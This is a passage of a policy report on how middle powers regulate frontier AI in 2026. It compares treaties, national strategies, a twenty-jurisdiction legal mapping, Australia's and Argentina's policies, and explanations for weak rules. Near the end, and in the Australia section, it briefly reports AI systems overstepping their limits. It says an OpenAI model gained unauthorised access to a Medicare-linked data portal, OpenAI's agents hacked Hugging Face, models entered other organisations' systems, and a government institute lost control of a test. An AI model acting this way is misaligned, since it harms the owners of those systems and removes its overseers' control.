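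The treaty is looser about private companies. Each country must deal with the risks companies create, but it can either apply the treaty's obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures". This flexibility helped to get the United States to sign. National defence is outside the treaty, countries can exempt national security activities, and most research before release is also exempt. The treaty has no compute threshold, no required test for dangerous abilities and no fines. Countries report to a conference of the parties on what they have done.

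The convention shows that middle powers can negotiate a binding text with the United States taking part. To reach agreement, however, they let each government decide how far to bind its companies, and regulatory competition distorts that decision. A coalition that wanted to stop its members from undercutting one another would have to settle that question together.

### The six questions

| Question | Canada's 2026 strategy | Proposed stability board | Council of Europe convention |
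|---|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | Not on frontier developers | Undecided; the financial model is not | Yes, on countries that ratify it |
| Does it reach the developer? | Only if the developer cooperates | Only through members' own laws, on the financial model | Each country decides how |
| Does it state what passing means? | No | No | No; it sets general principles |
| Who checks? | The safety institute, without a right of access | Undecided | Governments, which report to one another |
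| What happens on failure? | Nothing | Undecided | No fines |
| Has it changed anyone's conduct? | No frontier developer is known to have changed | No | Countries have signed, but no developer is known to have changed |

Canada's commercial aims did more to keep it from passing an AI law than to weaken one. Solomon's promise not to regulate alone came with a plan to attract investment and grow Canadian companies, and the safety institute got a small share of the money. His later campaign for an international board is consistent with that promise, but it also lets Canada put off domestic requirements until other countries agree. Carney has signed a call, launched at the UN in September, for control of frontier AI models. Canada also joined an AI safety declaration that autumn, which Global News reported under the headline *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it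 do?* (2026). Without waiting for other countries, the government could at least give its own institute the right to examine models sold in Canada.

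## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares existing measures on the six questions. It leaves out proposals that no legislature or group of governments had adopted by early December 2026, such as Britain's cyber amendment, Japan's draft bill and Canada's global technology stability board.

| Measure | Is it binding? | Does it reach the developer? | Does it state what passing means? | Who checks? | What happens on failure? | Has it changed conduct? |
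|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, as Ireland enforces it | Yes | Yes, when it uses personal data | Partly | The Irish regulator; other authorities can object | Large fines or orders, which appeals can delay for years | Yes; AI companies dropped plans to train on private messages |
| Financial sandboxes in Britain and Singapore | Only on firms that join | Rarely | Yes, in an unpublished test plan | The regulator | The firm cannot expand its regulated business | Yes, but not among frontier developers |
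| Britain's AI Security Institute | No | Yes, if the developer agrees | No | Government scientists | The developer decides | Yes; developers repaired safeguards |
| South Korea's AI Framework Act | Yes | Yes, above the compute threshold | No | The developer, which reports to the ministry | An order, then a very small fine | Little sign so far |
| Japan's code and 2025 law | The law is, without penalties | Yes, but it can decline to report | No | The company | Guidance, possibly public naming | Companies publish more |
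| Singapore's testing tools | No | Rarely | No | The company or a tester it hires | Nothing | Companies use the tests |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes | Yes | Partly | The developer, outside evaluators and the AI Office | Orders, withdrawal or large fines, none so far | Developers signed the Code and answer to the AI Office |
| AI summits | No | Yes, through company promises | No | Outside groups, unofficially | Bad publicity | Several developers wrote safety frameworks |
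| Canada's 2026 strategy | Not on frontier developers | Only if the developer cooperates | No | The safety institute, without a right of access | Nothing | No sign so far |
| Council of Europe convention | On countries that ratify it | Each country decides how | No | Governments, which report to one another | No fines | No sign so far among developers |

No measure in the table sets a level of danger at which every developer must hold back a model. The EU comes closest, because its Code of Practice expects developers to say which risks are unacceptable, but each developer sets its own threshold.

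Legal force does not reliably predict which measures have changed what AI developers do. Companies dropped plans to train on private messages after informal warnings from Ireland's data protection authority, and Anthropic and OpenAI repaired flaws that Britain's institute had found. The Irish authority could have followed its warnings with an order. The British institute had no such power, but the companies had their own reasons to fix the flaws. Neither example is evidence that a government without legal powers could persuade a developer to do something expensive, such as delaying a release.

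The binding AI rules have also had little time to work, since the EU began enforcing its rules for model developers only in August 2026 and South Korea has suspended fines.

### The mapping of twenty jurisdictions

These cases are among the best known, so they may not be typical. The broadest evidence comes from the August 2026 study by Schwab and colleagues, who compared rules for general-purpose AI in the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions. The nineteen are Britain, France, Germany and Switzerland in Europe; India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in Asia; Brazil, Chile and Peru in Latin America; Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa in Africa; Israel and the United Arab Emirates in the Middle East; and Canada and Australia. The team chose the jurisdictions for regional spread and for languages it could read, not at random, so the study's percentages may not hold elsewhere.

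Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They included a law, bill, guideline or strategy if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI, or if it dealt with a risk specific to such AI. From each document they extracted the provisions in four areas:

- assessing large-scale risks;
- evaluating models and verifying claims about them;
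- prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and detecting breaches;
- reporting serious incidents.

The researchers recorded who had to act, what legal form the document took and how firmly it was worded. They also recorded when a full search of one area in one country found nothing. They collected 382 provisions from 101 documents and confirmed 205 absences. An AI model proposed most of the codes, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. Outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

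The method measures what documents require, not whether anyone complies. The researchers usually made one record for each section of a document, so a long guideline can count for more than a short, strict ban. They took their definitions partly from the EU's AI Act, so it is unsurprising that the EU covers the four areas most fully. They also left out defence, national security and companies' voluntary promises, so the commitments from the Seoul summit do not appear.

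### Agreement on form, disagreement on force

Schwab and colleagues conclude that middle powers agree on the form of AI rules but differ on their legal force. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one provision in all four areas, counting EU law for France and Germany. But only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 per cent, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil 18, while half of the jurisdictions have none of their own. Japan and Kenya cover all four areas but have no binding provisions.

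Binding provisions also often don't cover the developer. Britain has twelve, the most after the EU and Brazil, but all are in two Acts on online safety and crime, and none puts a duty on the company that builds a general-purpose model. Brazil's binding provisions come from criminal law and from rules for its courts and elections.

The gap is clearest in evaluation. The researchers found 136 provisions on testing models or checking claims about them, in sixteen jurisdictions. Six are in binding law, and only four of those require anyone to carry out an evaluation. One is Article 30 of the Korean Act, under which a developer can leave its model unverified without breaking the law. A second covers AI in Brazilian courts, and a third is an assessment that the EU's AI Office performs itself. The fourth, the EU's duty on developers of models with systemic risk, is the only binding requirement for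 a developer to test its own model.

Ninety of the 136 provisions specify self-assessment, in which the organisation responsible for a model or system tests it. Thirty allow an independent third party to do the testing, and some allow either. Most provisions name a type of test but not the result that would count as a failure. Only two, one British and one European, call for tests of human uplift, which measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do. These tests are the most relevant to whether a chatbot could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

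The other areas have similar gaps. The sample contains 127 prohibitions, and 56 per cent of them do not specify who would detect a breach. None defines a capability level at which the ban takes effect. Of the 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents, only three include both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. At the end of July 2026, no country outside the EU had a binding requirement in force for model providers to report serious AI incidents.

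A document's legal form can be a poor guide to its effect, however. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies treat ministry guidance as an instruction, partly because they want government contracts. In Chile, the consumer agency recommended that chatbots identify themselves as AI. Companies resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now do so, according to another expert. These accounts come from a handful of interviews. The Japanese one is also in tension with the Japanese government's November 2026 report that some companies had not cooperated with its inquiries under a law without penalties. Guidance may work well on firms that depend on a ministry for contracts and much less well on foreign developers.

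### Why a snapshot cannot show dilution

The mapping shows how strong the rules were on one date, but showing that someone weakened them would require comparing them with an earlier version. A country that proposed a binding rule and dropped it can have the same record as one that never considered a binding rule. South Africa is the only jurisdiction with no relevant provisions. Its government withdrew a draft national AI policy in April 2026, but the count would be the same if it had never drafted one.

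The evidence of dilution in the EU and South Korea came from comparing the European Parliament's draft with the final AI Act, and the Korean Act with the ministry's later guidelines.

Schwab and colleagues suggest repeating the exercise after a year. That would show which binding rules had appeared or disappeared, but it would miss laws that ministers decided not to propose, which is where the political drag effect occurs.

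### Australia's retreat from mandatory guardrails

The researchers found 45 provisions in Australia, more than in any other jurisdiction outside the EU, and the binding ones apply only to particular sectors. Because the count is a snapshot, it does not reflect the government's recent decision to abandon a plan for wider binding rules.

In 2024 the Australian government explored mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, but the National AI Plan it published on 2 December 2025 dropped them. MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan* explains that existing laws, such as those on privacy, consumer protection and online safety, would cover the risks instead of a separate AI Act. A new safety institute with A$30 million would advise on any gaps.

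The same plan aimed to attract investment in advanced data centres, according to Reuters' *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules* (2025). IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* reports that the plan also sought to improve the country's reputation as a place to invest in AI. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called the decision on guardrails a "major reversal" and said avoiding big legal changes made sense given the plan's main goal. The timing and stated aims fit the dilution theory well, but they do not prove that any company had threatened to stay away.

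The policy lasted less than a year. In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI reported this, and the government ordered a review in September. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a regulator with the power to impose significant penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

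Frontier developers operating in Australia would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep them secure during development and use, and notify the government quickly of incidents. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also lists risk assessments and continuing disclosure of the companies' safety frameworks. The Australian plan is stricter than the Korean Act on two points, since it calls for outside evaluation and promises penalties that officials describe as significant.

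EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that the government presented the duties as a way to build trust and attract investment. In 2025, the government had appealed to investors with the lack of new rules. Ministers can evidently use attracting investment to justify either policy, so their speeches about competitiveness are weak evidence of why they chose one.

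The duties apply to frontier developers and do not restore the guardrails for other businesses that use AI in high-risk settings. The government has set no date for the legislation. It has already abandoned one plan for binding rules, so it may drop this one too if its priorities change.

### Argentina's offer of unregulated AI

Argentina is not in the sample, but it has made the most open offer of light rules. In June 2026 President Javier Milei wrote in the Financial Times that his government was committed to keeping AI "unregulated". He also proposed a new legal category, the "non-human corporation", for companies run entirely by AI agents or robots, as Buenos Aires Times' *Milei promises tech firms new laws and ‘unregulated’ AI in Argentina* (2026) reports. In October he told the US Chamber of Commerce that Argentina would leave AI free.

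As part of the offer, a bill would cut corporate tax from 25 to 15 per cent for projects worth at least $1 billion in AI and other new industries. A data centre with $100 million a year in taxable profit would save $10 million a year. The bill had cleared a Senate committee by 21 November and could reach a full vote from December, according to Premici (2026), in *El Senado avanza con el Súper RIGI*.

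There is little evidence so far that investment followed the offer, and the largest announced project came before it. In October 2025 OpenAI and an Argentine company, Sur Energy, signed a letter of intent for a data centre in Patagonia costing up to $25 billion. OpenAI's *Argentina's AI opportunity* (2025) described it as potentially the first Latin American site of Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme. Buenos Aires Times' *Chau GPT?* (2026) found that more than six months later nobody had submitted the project to the government. The government had approved 17 projects and was evaluating 23 more under an earlier incentive scheme for large investments, but Stargate was not among them.

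*Argentina's Milei pitches a regulation-free AI haven*, an Associated Press story carried by KSL, reported plenty of interest in the pitch by November 2026. Representatives of OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Oracle had visited Milei or his aides, and a Polish energy company planned a $3 billion data centre in Patagonia. But the company had no customer for it, and Argentina still lagged behind its neighbours in competing to become the region's data centre hub.

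Companies may need more time, because the offer was six months old and the tax cut was not yet law. But the offer of no AI rules may also matter little to them. A data centre in Patagonia would probably serve customers abroad, and if its owner runs a model that Europeans use, the EU's rules apply to that model wherever the computers are. Argentina can exempt a company only from Argentine rules, which would mainly affect companies selling to Argentines or developers that feared local limits on training.

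The companies themselves cited other attractions. The Polish company mentioned the fights over access to electricity in the United States and Europe, and a founder of Sur Energy said its project would not be possible without the incentive scheme. Argentina's handicap is also economic. TeleSemana's *El Súper RIGI y el dilema digital* (2026) cites an OECD report that ranked the country last in the region for foreign direct investment. Chile and Brazil offer tax benefits too, but ask for more in return, such as technology transfer or contracts for local suppliers.

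Argentina had no general AI safety law to weaken, so Milei's offer is not dilution in the ordinary sense. It could still affect other countries if their ministers believed it was working. AS/COA's *What Argentina Needs to Fulfill its AI Ambitions* argues that investors and consumers need a different kind of promise.

### Do AI rules change where firms invest?

The race-to-the-bottom theory depends on companies moving, or at least on ministers believing that they will. The evidence about AI companies is indirect, and each kind measures something different.

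The 2022 survey that Tran cites recorded what start-ups said they might do, not where they went. The Centre for the Governance of AI counted actual delayed and withheld releases, but holding back a model is much easier than moving an office. Abiri's figure for European AI investment has no comparison group. The study of British sandbox firms by Cornelli and colleagues had one, but those firms sold financial services, and the regulator helped them as well as imposing conditions.

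Lancieri and his colleagues draw on the history of competition policy, privacy law, intellectual property and cloud computing. They argue that governments and companies have to balance two risks: arbitrage, in which firms use the most lenient country, and fragmentation, in which every country has different rules. Fragmentation might lead a company to prefer a stricter common rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sells in ten countries, each with its own light rule that costs $3 million to meet. It would pay $30 million in total, so a single stricter rule that costs $12 million and satisfies all ten would save it $18 million. This may be why the heads of three leading developers asked the G7 for common rules, although they also wanted the United States to lead the group that wrote them.

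None of these works measures whether an AI law caused a company to relocate. A study that did so would have to compare investment before and after a law with investment in similar countries without one. Even then, the law's effect would be hard to separate from the effects of electricity prices, subsidies and the supply of engineers, which have all changed quickly during the AI boom.

### Five explanations for weak rules

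Weak rules may result from competition for industry, lobbying by a national champion, pressure from the United States, a lack of technical capacity, or a deliberate plan to build expertise before passing a law. Looking at who gained from the weak rules can help distinguish these causes. Competition for industry should lead to concessions for firms that could go elsewhere, while American pressure should mainly help American developers.

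South Korea best supports the competition explanation, because its officials openly gave competitiveness as a reason for light rules. But the companies that gained most were Korean hospitals, banks and employers, few of which could move abroad. Officials seem to have been protecting home industry from extra costs more than trying to attract foreign firms. Australia's November 2026 announcement counts against competition as a full explanation, because the same government that had dropped its guardrails while seeking investment proposed binding duties while still seeking investment.

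The mapping offers another, ambiguous clue. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted bills with some of the most demanding duties for AI developers, while several countries with stronger AI industries prefer voluntary measures. Schwab and colleagues ask whether ambition falls as industry grows, but say they cannot tell from their data. None of the four bills has passed. Two experts say that the Chilean government that took office in March 2026 did not support the bill, and that universities, companies and civil society groups had all opposed it at public hearings. Strict laws are easy to draft, and the EU and South Korea have passed binding laws despite having AI companies to protect.

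France is the strongest example of lobbying by a national champion, as it took up Mistral's case against binding duties on models. Singapore is evidence against such lobbying as a general explanation for weak rules, because it has relied on voluntary tools without a frontier developer to protect. A national champion can therefore explain why a particular government resists a particular rule, but many countries without a champion also have weak rules.

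The best evidence for American pressure is Britain's decision in early 2025 to delay its AI bill, which The Guardian's sources attributed partly to a wish to align with the Trump administration. Washington later asked developers to withhold models from the British institute, but that cannot explain the missing law, because Britain had already gone without one for years. The EU is the clearest counterexample, since it applied its rules for general-purpose models on schedule despite American objections and delayed the high-risk rules that European companies disliked most.

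Lack of technical capacity explains part of the EU's delay, since neither the standards nor many of the national authorities were ready. Britain is evidence against this as a general explanation, since it probably has the best government testers of any middle power but still has no frontier AI law. The mapping also supports this, since nearly all the evaluation bodies in it lack the power to act on their results. Giving them that power would require a law but, at least at first, few new scientists.

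For a few years, a plan to build expertise before imposing requirements would look much the same as weakness. Schwab and colleagues found 23 provisions that create testing bodies, programmes or toolkits without requiring anyone to undergo a test. They come from governments including Britain, Japan, Canada, Singapore and Nigeria, as well as the EU. The strongest evidence that the sequence is deliberate comes from Britain, where Sunak gave the need to build expertise first as his reason for waiting, and ministers now propose powers that draw on what the institute has learned.

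Canada counts against it. Its safety institute is growing, but the 2026 strategy proposes no law for frontier developers. A Canadian expert told the researchers not to expect a general AI law, because the government's priority was commercialisation. A government that really planned to legislate later could say what its scientists needed to learn first. Britain did not do this either, so it is hard to tell whether its government was following a plan or repeatedly postponing legislation.

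These explanations can all be true at once, and their weight differs between countries. Protecting home industry fits South Korea, France and the EU's delay better than the other explanations do. It fits Britain less well, because a frontier law there would mostly affect American companies, and fear of losing their investment or offending Washington could also explain the government's behaviour.

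### What pushed rules upward

Britain, Australia and Japan proposed binding duties for frontier developers within about a month of each other in autumn 2026. Each had previously relied mainly on voluntary measures or existing laws. Their proposals followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, models from Anthropic and OpenAI entered other organisations' systems, and Britain's own institute lost control of a test.

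Australia is the clearest case of incidents changing policy. After a foreign company's model entered a government system, the government ordered a review of the breach, which led to the new duties. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) also links the announcement to wider unease about hacking incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic. In Japan, the threat of cyberattacks using advanced models also mattered, but the government complained as well that companies had not answered its questions.

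Incidents had been increasing for some time without this effect. Schwab and colleagues cite the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, which recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Much of that growth may reflect better reporting. The 2026 cases probably mattered more because the companies admitted them and because Australian ministers had to explain the Medicare breach to voters.

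Washington's change in attitude may also help explain the timing. Trump's AI task force endorsed mandatory incident reporting ten days before the British amendment and a month before Albanese's announcement. But Australia had already ordered its review in September, so the American change may have made the proposals easier to put forward without prompting them.

All three proposals would fall mostly on foreign companies. Strict rules are much easier to propose when domestic industry does not have to pay for them, as South Korea's duty for the largest models had already shown. This helps explain why governments responded to incidents with rules for frontier developers while continuing to ease the burden on domestic users of AI. It may also limit how far the rules go, since a country that later has its own frontier developer will face the same pressure France did.

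Schwab and colleagues also cite an argument from Chatham House that countries will coordinate their AI rules only after a cross-border crisis, and only where they can build on existing institutions. The Medicare breach crossed a border, but Australia responded with its own regulator. Britain and Japan also chose domestic law. All three proposals cover incident reporting, and Australia's and Britain's also include some model testing. The governments could therefore agree on common reporting forms, deadlines and test methods while their laws are still in draft, which would be easier than reconciling three finished systems later.
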